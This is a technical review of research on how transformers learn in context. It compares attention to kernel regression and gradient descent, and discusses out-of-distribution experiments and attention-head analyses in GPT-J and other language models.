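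*What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for high-dimensional inputs, the error on a nonlinear task exactly equals the error on a linear task with the signal scaled by c_1 and extra label noise of variance Σ_{k≠1} c_k². More pretraining, more varied tasks and longer prompts cannot bring the error below the variance of that noise. For g(z) = sin z, the linear term contributes c_1² = 0.368 to the labels' variance, and the head can never predict the remaining 0.064. If c_1 = 0, as for g(z) = z² − 1, the head learns nothing about the task. Without a ridge penalty, it fits noise and does worse than always predicting zero. By the paper's formula, its error is twice that of predicting zero when the number of training prompts is half or double the square of the input dimension.

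Softmax attention avoids this limit in principle, because the earlier formula for Gaussian inputs and an unlimited context gives a blurred version of g(a·x) that keeps some of g's curvature. But at β = 1 the weights are so uneven that a useful average needs more than about e^d examples in d dimensions.

### A nonlinear step before or after attention

The missing shape has to come from another part of the network. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two places for it. The "kernel learner" applies a fixed nonlinear feature map to each input, followed by a trained linear attention layer. The "feature learner" applies linear attention to the raw inputs, then passes the single number it outputs through a trained curve.

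The main experiment used inputs with 32 coordinates and labels

g(z) = (√3/2)z + (√2/4)(z² − 1)

plus a little noise in training. Three quarters of the variance is linear and one quarter quadratic. The kernel learner had all 559 linear and quadratic features, so it could represent g exactly. It had 559² = 312,481 attention weights to train, and the feature learner had 32² = 1,024. There were only 24 training tasks, each with its own direction a. Every prompt contained 1,024 examples, and the number of training prompts ranged from 288 to 1.2 million. On this scale, always predicting zero has an error of 1.

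| Training prompts | Model | Error on the 24 training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Feature learner | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Kernel learner | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| No limit (theory) | Feature learner | 0.035 | 0.357 |
| No limit (theory) | Kernel learner | 0.023 | 0.671 |

The kernel learner eventually outperforms the feature learner on tasks from training, where its many weights help, but it remains much worse on new tasks. The 24 training directions cover at most 24 of the feature learner's 32 dimensions and at most 24 of the kernel learner's 559, so training leaves nearly all of the kernel learner's similarity function undetermined.

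For both models, the error peaks sharply when the number of prompts is close to the number of attention weights. This peak is near 1,000 prompts for the feature learner and near 300,000 for the kernel learner. According to the theory of Gu and colleagues, the kernel learner does better than the feature learner on new tasks only when there are few prompts and the feature learner is near its peak. Training on more varied tasks removes the kernel learner's advantage on old tasks.

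These results concern pretraining. The two models also need very different numbers of examples in the prompt, and Gu and colleagues prove this for unlimited pretraining and noiseless labels. The kernel learner has to estimate a coefficient for every feature, and there are about d^k/k! features of degree k, so it needs on the order of d^k examples to recover that part of g. The feature learner estimates only the d coordinates of a. With n = αd examples, where α is now just a ratio, its error in high dimensions is

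1 − Σ_k c_k² r^k, where r = c_1²/(c_1² + 1/α)

The feature learner improves on all degrees together. For the g in the experiment and α = 4, its error is 0.30 and the kernel learner's is 0.44. As n grows, the kernel learner's error levels off near 0.25, the limit for linear attention, until n approaches d². With 1,000 input coordinates, the kernel learner needs about two million examples to recover half of the quadratic part, while the feature learner needs about 3,200.

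The comparison relies on every task having the same g, so that training can store the shape of g in the final curve and the prompt has to supply only the direction. It also requires c_1 ≠ 0. For g(z) = z² − 1, the feature learner's attention layer would find no direction, while quadratic features would still work, given enough examples. Training also fits the final curve to one prompt length. A longer prompt at test time always helps the kernel learner but can make the feature learner worse, because attention's output is then less noisy than the outputs the curve was fitted to.

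### How much the word "kernel" still rules out

Many procedures predict with a weighted sum of labels, as in the earlier least-squares example. A kernel can produce the weights for almost all of them if the features can be chosen freely.

Any method that predicts Σ_i w_i y_i is a kernel sum over the labels, however the weights depend on the inputs, provided the query differs from all the examples. Let example i have a feature vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let the query have the feature vector (w_1, ..., w_n). The inner product of the query's features with those of example i is then w_i, and inner products of features always form a kernel in the strict sense.

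These features depend on the whole context. The claim is stronger if the features must be the same in every prompt, because the weight on an example can then depend only on that example and the query. Replacing another example must leave that weight unchanged, apart from any common factor such as 1/n. One linear attention layer meets this condition, but least squares on the raw inputs does not.

We can check whether a prediction is linear in the labels by doubling every label in the prompt. A kernel sum then doubles too. In the feature learner, attention's output doubles, but the model then passes that output through a curve with a quadratic term, so the final prediction does not simply double. Therefore, no features that ignore the labels can make its prediction a kernel sum.

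## Do small transformers learn the algorithms that the theorems construct?

When researchers ran this doubling test on trained transformers, the predictions stopped doubling once the labels went well beyond the range used in training. Von Oswald et al. and Dragutinović et al. found that single attention layers trained on simple tasks end up close to the constructed gradient step. Deeper networks resemble standard algorithms on prompts like those in training, but often differ from these algorithms on other prompts.

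### What a universality theorem builds

*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that two layers of softmax attention, with only linear maps around them, can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a compact set. Earlier proofs of this kind needed feed-forward layers or many layers of attention.

Their building block is a clipped linear function. It equals z = w·x + t when z lies between two limits a and b, and it stays at the nearer limit otherwise. To compute it, they divide the interval from a to b into p equal steps and place an "anchor" L_k at the start of each step. A linear map in front of the attention layer writes the anchors into the keys and values. The score of anchor k is a large negative multiple of

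k(L_0 + L_k − 2z)

This expression is the squared distance (z − L_k)², up to a positive factor and a term that is the same for every anchor. Softmax therefore puts nearly all its weight on the anchor nearest to z, and the layer outputs that anchor's value. With limits 0 and 3 and six steps, the anchors are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and the output for z = 1.3 is about 1.5. With 300 steps, the spacing adds an error of at most 0.01. The ReLU is a special case of a clipped linear function, and sums of ReLUs can approximate any continuous function.

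In this report's terms, the layer is a Nadaraya–Watson average with a very narrow Gaussian window. But its data points are anchors stored in the weights, and the labelled examples in the prompt have no special role. The theorem covers continuous functions of the prompt, which include both ridge regression on the context and a constant function that ignores the examples and always returns the same number.

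Other constructions are more specific. Hu and colleagues show that softmax attention can carry out gradient descent on the context. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) builds weights that compute ridge regression to any desired precision, and *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds weights that approximate the least-squares formula without iterating. Since constructions exist for several different algorithms, the existence of one is not evidence that training finds that algorithm.

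### From existence to training

Zhao treats what a network can express and what training selects as separate questions. The stationary-point theorems described earlier go beyond the first question but do not settle the second, because training may not reach the weights they identify and other weights may have a lower loss. The optimality result in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* is stronger, but it covers only a single layer of linear attention, while the experiments below use deep softmax networks.

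There is also direct evidence that training falls short of what the architecture allows. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues trained transformers on least-squares problems that have an exact solution. The squared error levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above what simple algorithms such as gradient descent achieve. Looking for the cause, they found that transformers struggle to learn even to multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry with high precision. Every gradient step in the constructions relies on such products. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), like Zhao, studies the limits of the architecture separately from the difficulties of optimization.

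### An identity that holds for every softmax layer

Ren and Liu connect softmax attention to gradient descent without assuming anything about the weights. Let φ be the feature map of the exponential kernel, so that φ(k)·φ(q) = exp(k·q). Their "dual" model is linear in these features:

g(u) = Wφ(u)

The head's own keys k_i and values v_i serve as training inputs and labels for this model. The loss is

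L(W) = −(1/(ηD)) Σ_i v_i·Wφ(k_i)

where η is the learning rate and D is a number to be chosen. One gradient step from W = 0 gives

W = (1/D) Σ_i v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ

The learning rate has cancelled, because the loss contains its inverse. Applying the trained model to the query vector q gives

g(q) = (1/D) Σ_i exp(k_i·q) v_i

If D is the sum of the exponentials, this is exactly the output of softmax attention.

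The identity is useful because it turns a question about attention into one about a linear model, for which learning theory has many tools. Ren and Liu derive a bound on the generalization error that depends on the number of example tokens. They also compare the loss with the losses used in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to related inputs, and use the comparison to design modified attention layers.

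However, the derivation uses no property of W_Q, W_K or W_V. It holds for an untrained head with random weights and for a head that copies the previous word. It also holds for the "elimination" heads described earlier, because φ acts on the queries and keys after W_Q and W_K have been applied. Since the identity holds whatever the weights are, it cannot be evidence that training produced one algorithm rather than another. A claim such as "W_V copies the labels and W_QᵀW_K is close to a multiple of the identity matrix" could be false of a trained head, so testing it can provide such evidence.

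The loss also has the same form as the odd loss that gives the plain sum of labels, which never penalizes overshooting. A second gradient step would add the same matrix again.

*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) uses the same identity to describe in-context learning as knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. When the prompt contains some earlier query tokens as well as the labelled examples, the attention output is a sum over the examples plus a sum over the query tokens. Ren and Liu call the sum over the query tokens the initial weights of the dual model and the sum over the examples the gradient step. Li, Liu and Li swap these two roles without changing anything in the layer.

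They then obtain the examples' part from another loss, the mean squared difference between Wφ(k_i) and v_i. At W = 0 this loss has the same gradient as the first one, up to a constant factor, so one gradient step from there gives the same result. The identity therefore doesn't determine which loss the layer reduces, or even which tokens are the training data.

### Directions missing from training

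Trained transformers can match classical algorithms closely. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), a transformer trained on linear functions of 20 inputs had a relative error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, where always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Least squares has zero error from 20 examples on. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* reports close matches to gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares. Several groups have since looked for prompts on which the transformers and these algorithms make different predictions.

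Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, also used 20-dimensional inputs, 40 examples and labels without noise. During training, every input lay in the same randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They tested the transformer on inputs from the ten perpendicular directions and on inputs that used all 20 dimensions. Its error was low in the training subspace but rose sharply outside it. When they blended inputs from the training subspace with inputs from the perpendicular directions, the error rose gradually with the perpendicular share.

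Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent treat the two subspaces alike, since rotating all the inputs together leaves every product x·x_i unchanged, so none of them can describe the transformer's behaviour on all prompts. But the experiment does not rule out a gradient step with a learned similarity. The gradient for the weights that first multiply the input is proportional to the input, so training never adjusts those weights in directions missing from the training inputs, and they stay near their random starting values. A network that had learned perfect gradient descent in the training subspace would probably fail outside it too.

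Hill and colleagues also ran a version in which the inputs used all 20 directions but the slopes w of the linear functions came from a 10-dimensional subspace. The results were very similar. My objection about untrained input weights does not apply there, but the best predictor for those training tasks assigns no slope to the missing directions, so a transformer that had learned its training task well should fail on tasks with slopes outside the subspace.

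Hill and colleagues also report a gap within the training distribution. With more than 20 examples, the error of least squares was several orders of magnitude below the transformer's. This rules out exact least squares as the transformer's algorithm, but not a regularized fit, because the error of their ridge baseline was also far above that of least squares.

The network's internal representations also differed for unfamiliar prompts. For training-like prompts, the final representations varied mostly along the same two directions. Hill and colleagues used this pattern to fit a region meant to contain 95% of training-like prompts. It contained 94% of new training-like prompts but only 19% of prompts from the perpendicular subspace. For a transformer trained on all 20 directions, the figures were 91% and 93%.

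Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found much better generalization with a milder restriction. They used ten inputs, 50 examples per prompt and slopes w of length one. They trained 12 models on slopes from a cap of the sphere, meaning all directions within some angle of a fixed centre, with angles from 15° to 180°. Without label noise, models trained on caps of less than about 120° did well only inside the cap, while those trained on larger caps did well on the whole sphere. With noise of variance 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

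Even a small cap contains slopes with components in every direction, unlike the subspaces of Hill and colleagues. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° also covers 94% of the sphere, so training left out little of the task space. Still, a slope opposite the cap's centre is at least 60° from every training task, and the models handled such slopes well.

Any rule that is linear in the labels, such as least squares, works for −w if it works for w, because reversing every label reverses the prediction. A model that learned such a rule from slopes on half the sphere would therefore work on the other half too. Models trained on half the sphere performed poorly outside it, so they had not learned such a rule. Inside the training region, models trained on smaller caps beat least squares when there were few examples, because they had learned which slopes were likely.

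The models with larger caps resembled least squares much more, although their error did not drop to zero after ten examples. Their good generalization means that they had not found the best predictor for their training tasks, because that predictor averages over the slopes in the cap and so performs badly on slopes far outside it.

Other comparisons suggest that trained transformers do not all use the same algorithm. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work on adversarial prompts, which are altered to make a particular model fail. These attacks transferred poorly between transformers trained from different random starts, and between transformers and classical algorithms. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), models generalized well within one type of function-fitting problem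 but not from one type to another.

### Labels larger than those in training

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested how transformers handle changes in the scale of the coefficients of one-variable polynomials. They trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each degree from 1 to 6. They drew inputs and coefficients from [−1, 1], added no noise, and used prompts of up to 41 points. At test time, they drew the coefficients from [−σ, σ] instead.

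This change amounts to multiplying every label by σ. A rule that is linear in the labels then makes errors σ times as large and squared errors σ² times as large. The table gives the squared errors for degree 1, with each method using the same examples.

| Method | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 | Growth from σ = 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 27.06 | 3,000,000-fold |
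| Nadaraya–Watson, Gaussian kernel | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 2.75 | 120-fold |
| Kernel ridge, Gaussian kernel | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.230 | 115-fold |
| Kernel ridge, polynomial kernel | 0.000022 | 0.000094 | 0.00021 | 0.0023 | 105-fold |

The kernel methods' predictions grow by roughly the expected factor of 100, while the transformer's grow by much less. When Naim and colleagues multiplied the labels of ordinary prompts directly, the transformer's predictions also grew more slowly than the labels. So no construction in which attention compares only the inputs and the layers add up labels or errors can describe these networks at every scale.

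As a share of the error from always predicting zero, the transformer's error is 2% at σ = 2, 15% at σ = 3 and 65% at σ = 10. In these terms the failure looks more gradual than the "cliff" Naim and colleagues describe, which is so steep partly because the error at σ = 1 is tiny.

They examined two possible causes. A standard transformer normalizes its final representation before reading off the prediction. They prove that this puts a fixed limit on the size of the output, so no such network can fit a straight line over an unlimited range. But a network trained without the final normalization failed in nearly the same way, with an error of 36 at σ = 10.

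The second suspected cause is attention that becomes too sharp. When the query moved beyond the training range, the first layer's weights became as concentrated as equal weights on about 1.8 tokens. Dot-product attention should behave this way, since multiplying the query vector by nine multiplies all the scores by nine. Flattening the weights did not fix the predictions, even when the model was trained with flatter attention from the start. Models with linear or sparse attention also failed outside the training range, as did two-layer networks with no feed-forward layers. The two causes therefore explain only part of the failure.

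Naim and colleagues also tried dividing each prompt's labels by their scale and multiplying the prediction by that scale afterwards. They report that the failure remained. Larger coefficients alone can't easily explain this, because after the division the prompts have the same distribution for every σ, so the relative error cannot depend on σ. The remaining failure presumably comes from other shifts, such as inputs outside the training range.

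Training on a wider range helped more. A model trained with inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 0.03 at σ = 5, compared with 4.29 for the original model, though its error rose to 1.61 at σ = 10. When the training range was −10 to 10, the error stayed below 0.5 throughout, but it was 0.13 at σ = 1. Error also rose outside the training range when the target functions were random neural networks with ten inputs. The relative error was 0.23 on familiar prompts and 0.77 when the inputs covered three times the original range.

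The networks may still do something like gradient descent on familiar prompts. The results of Liu and colleagues make it plausible that a network computes products accurately only over the range it trained on. If so, approximate gradient steps built from those products would also fail outside that range. The tests rule out a general-purpose algorithm, but they cannot distinguish an approximation to one that is accurate only within the training range from a different procedure that fits the same prompts.

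### A kernel that compares whole prompts

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, use kernel regression in another sense. Their data points are whole training prompts. Each prompt becomes one long vector z that contains all its examples and the query, and the prediction for a new prompt is

Σ_m c_m K(z, z_m)

The sum runs over the prompts seen in training, not over the examples in the current prompt. The kernel K is fixed in advance and depends only on the lengths of two such vectors and their inner product. The model has no attention and learns no features.

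The training prompts come from a limited set of T linear functions, with noisy labels. Two predictors serve as benchmarks. The memorizing predictor, which is optimal for the training tasks, averages over the T functions and gives more weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression on those examples, which is optimal for new functions drawn from the same Gaussian distribution as the training tasks.

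Kernel regression of this kind learns simple polynomials of the prompt first. With few training prompts, it predicts with the average of the T training functions. With more, it learns a term of degree three, so called because it multiplies an example's label, the example's input and the query. If the average training function is zero, this term is approximately

(d/(n + d + 1)) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)

for n examples with d inputs, each of variance 1/d. This is the sum that a linear attention head computes, so it is also the result of one gradient step from zero. The factor in front is even the step size that minimizes the error of such a step when the labels have no noise. A model without attention therefore arrives at almost the same function as the best single layer of linear attention.

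With still more training prompts, the kernel learns terms of higher degree, which depend on finer statistics of the T training functions and move the predictions towards the memorizing solution. The kernel therefore generalizes before it memorizes, which may also explain why the transformers of Goddard and colleagues did better on distant tasks than the best predictor for their training tasks.

Turnbull and Simon reproduce three signs that researchers often associate with in-context learning in transformers. They use random feature networks for most of these experiments, which behave like kernel methods because their features stay at their random initial values.

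The first sign that a transformer has learned such an algorithm is accuracy on tasks absent from training. Four training functions were enough for nearly perfect generalization with three inputs and 96 examples per prompt, because Turnbull and Simon chose functions that average zero and spread equally in all directions. The model showed no memorization even after a billion prompts.

The second is the effect of task diversity. With eight inputs and 15 examples, the model stayed close to the memorizing predictor on new tasks when trained on up to four functions, and approached ridge regression when trained on about 64.

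The third is transience, where a model learns to use its context but later loses this ability on new tasks. This happened to some of the classifiers of Dragutinović and colleagues. In one run, the error on new tasks fell between about 100,000 and a million training prompts, then rose again after about ten million. Other researchers attribute transience in transformers to competition between two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. But a model with fixed features can show transience even though it cannot form circuits, so transience alone is not evidence of them.

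We therefore cannot identify a mechanism inside attention from these three signs, or from agreement with one gradient step in predictions alone.

Turnbull and Simon tested the theory's prediction about real transformers by training 12-layer networks on 256 functions of eight inputs and changing only the statistics of the training set. In one version they removed the training set's fourth cumulant, which measures how far the tails of a distribution differ from those of a Gaussian. That network kept generalizing throughout training. A network whose training set had 30% of the usual fourth cumulant began to memorize later than one with ordinary Gaussian draws. All the networks were trained on the same number of functions, so that number alone does not determine when memorization begins. The experiment suggests that transformers learn these statistics in a similar order to kernels, but it doesn't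 show that they use fixed features.

Accuracy is better evidence of which algorithm a transformer has learned. With 20 inputs and 40 examples, the degree-three term alone has a relative error of 21/61, or about 34%, while the transformer in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* reached 0.06%, so it must compute much more than one gradient step. A kernel on whole prompts could in principle also learn higher-degree terms, but it learns slowly. Turnbull and Simon estimate that even the degree-three term takes about n²d²/2 training prompts, which is 320,000 here. Their kernel also accepts only prompts of one fixed length, while the attention constructions work with any number of examples, provided the step size stays small enough.

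## Do large language models use their examples in this way?

Ordinary text contains few lists of labelled examples, so training on it does not directly train a language model to do kernel regression. Some attention heads may still come close to it. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. In some of its heads, the attention weights alone are often enough to reproduce the model's answer.

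### Rebuilding GPT-J's answers

Han and colleagues gave GPT-J, which has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, prompts with labelled texts followed by an unlabelled one. They recorded the attention weights at the last token, where the model predicts the label. Much of the attention went to the end of the unlabelled text and to the first few tokens of the prompt. Some also concentrated on the examples' label tokens, as one would expect if the model averages labels.

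For each head, they took the largest attention weight anywhere in example i, called it a_i, and let the examples vote:

Σ_i a_i e(y_i) / Σ_i a_i

Here e(y_i) is a list with a 1 for the class y_i and a 0 for every other class. The formula is a Nadaraya–Watson average with the head's attention in place of the kernel. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the best head's vote matched GPT-J's answer 89.2% of the time. The heads that did well were in a few neighbouring layers past the middle of the network.

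The paper also summarizes the results for six tasks. The second and third columns below show how often the vote agreed with GPT-J.

| Task | Best head for the task | Best head overall | GPT-J's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 86.4% | 81.7% | 80.5% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 83.6% | 71.4% | 67.1% |
| Hateful tweets | 76.8% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Offensive tweets | 76.8% | 74.0% | 54.2% |
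| Ironic tweets | 73.2% | 64.2% | 51.9% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 62.8% | 62.2% | 38.3% |

On the last four tasks GPT-J is barely better than guessing, so the vote must also reproduce many of its mistakes. This is some evidence for the kernel account, but the agreement could also come from a model that tends to repeat the most common label in the prompt. Such a model would agree with the vote even if the vote counted every example equally. Picking the best of 448 heads also raises the figures a little.

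Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. On MNLI, the vote in the best head reportedly gave the correct label 97.4% of the time, while the model was right 38.3% of the time. If both figures come from the same prompts, and the agreement figure is for the same head, the vote and the model could agree on at most 40.9% of prompts, but the reported agreement is 62.8%. The vote's results for hateful and offensive tweets are also identical to three decimal places. I trust the general pattern more than any single entry.

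Han and colleagues tried the same vote with weights from two sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into a vector. On SST-2, these votes were right 50.3% and 52.3% of the time, about chance level, while the vote with the head's weights was right 78.9% of the time. The head therefore tends to give more weight to examples that share the query's sentiment, not just its wording or subject matter. Even if the vote is a kernel average, the earlier layers must already have done most of the classification.

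They also defined a similarity that does not depend on the prompt. They ran GPT-J on each text alone and took the inner product of the resulting next-token probabilities:

P(·|x)·P(·|x')

This is a kernel in the strict sense, with the probabilities as features. It correlated best with attention in the same heads that reproduced the model's answers well, although the correlations were not high. Simple linear models could also predict an example's label from the value vectors near its label token, and they could use the key vectors to predict what GPT-J would output after the example's text alone. This fits the kernel account, which requires the keys to encode the inputs and the values to encode the labels.

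### An ideal predictor that no longer needs the labels

Han and colleagues' theorem is about an ideal Bayesian predictor, not a transformer. It assumes that the training text comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits one token from each. It also assumes that each task has its own starting state, that a delimiter between examples marks a fresh start, and that the tasks produce text different enough for the examples to identify the task.

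For a text x, let T_x be the matrix whose entry (s, s') is the probability that the process, starting in state s, emits x and ends in state s'. Write its entries as one long vector t_x. The kernel is

k(x, x') = t_x·Σ⁻¹t_x'

where Σ is the covariance matrix of these vectors in the training text. The theorem bounds the difference between the kernel average of the labels and the Bayesian prediction by two terms. One shrinks like 1/√n as the number of examples grows. The other depends on how far the task's text departs from the training text as a whole, and no number of examples removes it.

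The proof shows separately that each predictor approaches the correct probability of y given x under the true task. The Bayesian predictor does so because the probability of every wrong task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Once all the probability is on one task, the labels in the prompt no longer affect its answer. The two predictors agree because both approach the correct probability, and any other predictor that approaches it would agree with them too. A model that uses the examples only to recognize the task, then answers from knowledge in its weights, fits the theorem just as well as a model that averages labels.

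Han and colleagues prefer the kernel average because one attention layer can compute it, while the exact Bayesian calculation multiplies a chain of matrices that grows with the prompt. They call the correspondence with attention a loose analogy. Their proof mistakenly treats T_x as giving the probability of a label given x, when it gives the probability of x and the label together. Dividing by the probability of x under the task would fix this, but the kernel would then depend on the task.

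### Reordering the examples

If a language model computes Σ_i k(x, x_i) y_i with a fixed kernel, shuffling the examples should not change its answer, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that shuffling often does change the answer, and Han and colleagues concede that their account cannot explain this.

Shen and colleagues (2023) used the same fact to argue that pretrained transformers do not learn from the examples in a prompt by gradient descent. Gradient descent on a batch of examples averages their gradients, so the order cannot matter. They gave LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, eight labelled news stories in ten orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. The probabilities changed with the order, so they concluded that the model's in-context learning and gradient descent cannot be the same algorithm.

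The argument rules out procedures that treat all examples alike, but a causal mask makes even a fixed, symmetric kernel depend on order. The small example with inputs and labels 0, 1 and 2, the Gaussian kernel and a step size of 1 shows this when each example attends only to itself and earlier examples, while the query attends to all three. With three or more layers, the results are as follows.

| Order of the examples | Coefficients for the examples at 0, 1 and 2 | Prediction at 3 |
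|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1.39 | 0.98 |
| 2, 1, 0 | −0.14, −0.21, 2.00 | 1.18 |

Without the mask, a deep stack predicts 1.27 in every order. The mask prevents the stack from correcting an early example for its overlap with later ones, so the coefficients depend on which example comes first. Even with the mask, a single layer would predict 1.35 in both orders, because the query attends to every label and no example has changed.

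Language models also encode the position of each token, so a head can give recent examples more weight. This weighting is still a kernel if position counts as part of the input. Order effects therefore refute the simplest version of the kernel account, in which one head averages the labels with weights that depend only on content, but are compatible with masked or position-dependent versions.

### Changing the labels

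With two classes labelled −1 and 1, reversing every label in the prompt reverses the sign of a kernel sum, so the model should switch to the opposite answer with the same confidence. If the labels are random, the sum is zero on average, and accuracy on a balanced task should fall to 50%.

Real language models often don't follow the labels in their examples as a kernel method would. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that models could do well even when the labels were random. Han and colleagues list this as a second phenomenon that their theory leaves unexplained, and suggest that the models also rely on linguistic cues and on what they learned in training. Early tests with flipped labels gave mixed results. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that small models mostly kept to their usual answers, while large ones could follow the flipped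 labels.

A kernel sum with a default answer can accommodate all of these results. As in the version of the representer theorem with a default function, let the log-odds of "positive" be

b(x) + S(x)

where b is what the model would say from its training and S is the kernel sum over the prompt. If reversing the labels leaves the weights unchanged, it turns b + S into b − S. Half the sum of the two log-odds gives b, and half their difference gives S. Suppose the log-odds are 3 with the correct labels and 1 with reversed labels. Then b = 2 and S = 1, so the examples do influence the answer but cannot overturn it. The model would also survive random labels quite well.

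This makes accuracy a poor test on familiar tasks such as film reviews, where b is probably large. It also makes the account rather easy to defend, since almost any pair of answers fits some b and S. Changing one label at a time would be a more demanding test, because in a sum with fixed weights, changing y_i has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the other labels are.

Han and colleagues can explain one label effect. Min and colleagues report that replacing the label words with an unrelated set lowers accuracy. A weighted vote can only return labels that the prompt contains, so it would give the substitute words instead of the expected ones.

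### Which examples count most

If the kernel falls with distance, as a Gaussian does, the examples closest to the query should have the most influence. Several researchers have improved accuracy by choosing prompt examples similar to the query from a larger collection. Han and colleagues compare this to using a narrower bandwidth, which reduces the bias of the average.

But similar examples would also help a model that uses the prompt only to identify the task. If the query is about French verbs, other questions about French verbs will show more clearly what kind of answer to give. The correlation between attention and prediction similarity in GPT-J is more specific evidence. Its direction supports the kernel account, but the correlation is weak and leaves most of the variation in the attention weights unexplained.

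### Is the prompt equivalent to fine-tuning?

Some researchers have made a stronger claim about gradient descent, that putting examples in a prompt changes a language model's behaviour in the same way as fine-tuning (further training the model's weights) on those examples. Shen and colleagues found that the two methods changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities differently. The results also varied with the dataset and the number of examples.

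They also object to the constructed weights. The matrices in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues are mostly zeros. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries of W_Q and W_K would have to be zero, and about 75% of those of W_V. LLaMA's matrices are much denser. However, rotating the hidden vectors fills in the zeros without changing what the layer computes, so the number of zeros is weak evidence about the algorithm. The rank of the query–key product would be a better test, because rotations don't change it.

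The other objection comes from checkpoints saved while GPT-J was training. Its in-context accuracy on news topics stayed roughly the same while its weights kept changing, so this ability does not depend on one particular set of weights. But different sets of weights can compute the same function, so the algorithm could have stayed the same too.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the main evidence for the fine-tuning claim. Dai and colleagues had found that the examples in a prompt changed each attention layer's output in a similar direction to fine-tuning. But they measured these changes by scaling each output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. Deutch and colleagues show that this makes unrelated changes look similar. If the original output is z and the two changes are unrelated random vectors with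 squared length 3|z|², the measured similarity is 0.25.

They then corrected the measures and applied them to 1.3-billion-parameter models, including one with random weights, which cannot learn from its prompt. For the change in attention outputs, the similarity averaged 0.09 over five tasks in both the trained and untrained models. For the change in attention scores, it averaged 0.22 in the trained model and 0.15 in the untrained one. Training can therefore explain at most a small part of this similarity.

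Deutch and colleagues also note that in fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on gradients from later layers, whereas when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the output of earlier layers. They applied the same restriction to fine-tuning by making every layer predict the next token on its own. This variant raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 across six tasks, which is still low.

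These results are evidence against the idea that a prompt imitates fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence about functional gradient descent. In the construction by Cheng and colleagues, the gradient steps update a separate function f, whose errors are stored in the label slots, and each layer depends only on what the previous layers have computed. Comparing a prompt with fine-tuning does not test for such steps.

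### Heads that copy

Two other kinds of attention heads have been the main candidates for explaining how language models use examples. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Maria Lopez" appears in a text and "Maria" appears again later, the head attends to "Lopez" and makes it more likely as the next word.

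This is itself a simple kernel method. Let each x_i be a token in the text and its label y_i the token that follows. The kernel is

k(x, x') = 1 if the two tokens are the same, and 0 otherwise

which is valid in the strict sense, with one feature per vocabulary entry. An average with this kernel predicts the continuations of earlier matches. It has no way to use an example that is merely similar, so it would be of little help with a film review that shares no key phrase with those in the prompt.

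*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads account for in-context learning. But it measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as learning from labelled examples. Another problem is that disabling most other heads increased this measure, because a model that predicts less well from general knowledge has more to gain from the context.

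### Heads that carry a description of the task

Function vector heads work differently. Todd and colleagues, and independently Hendel and colleagues, found that averaging certain heads' outputs over many prompts for the same task gives a vector that represents the task. Adding this vector to a model's hidden states makes the model perform the task even if the prompt contains no useful examples.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score heads for induction, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention went from each repeated token to the token after its first occurrence. To score heads for function vectors, they shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for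 the same task, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

In seven models, the top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Even so, heads that ranked high on one score usually ranked in about the top tenth on the other. Disabling induction heads to see what they do may therefore also disable heads that partly carry the task description.

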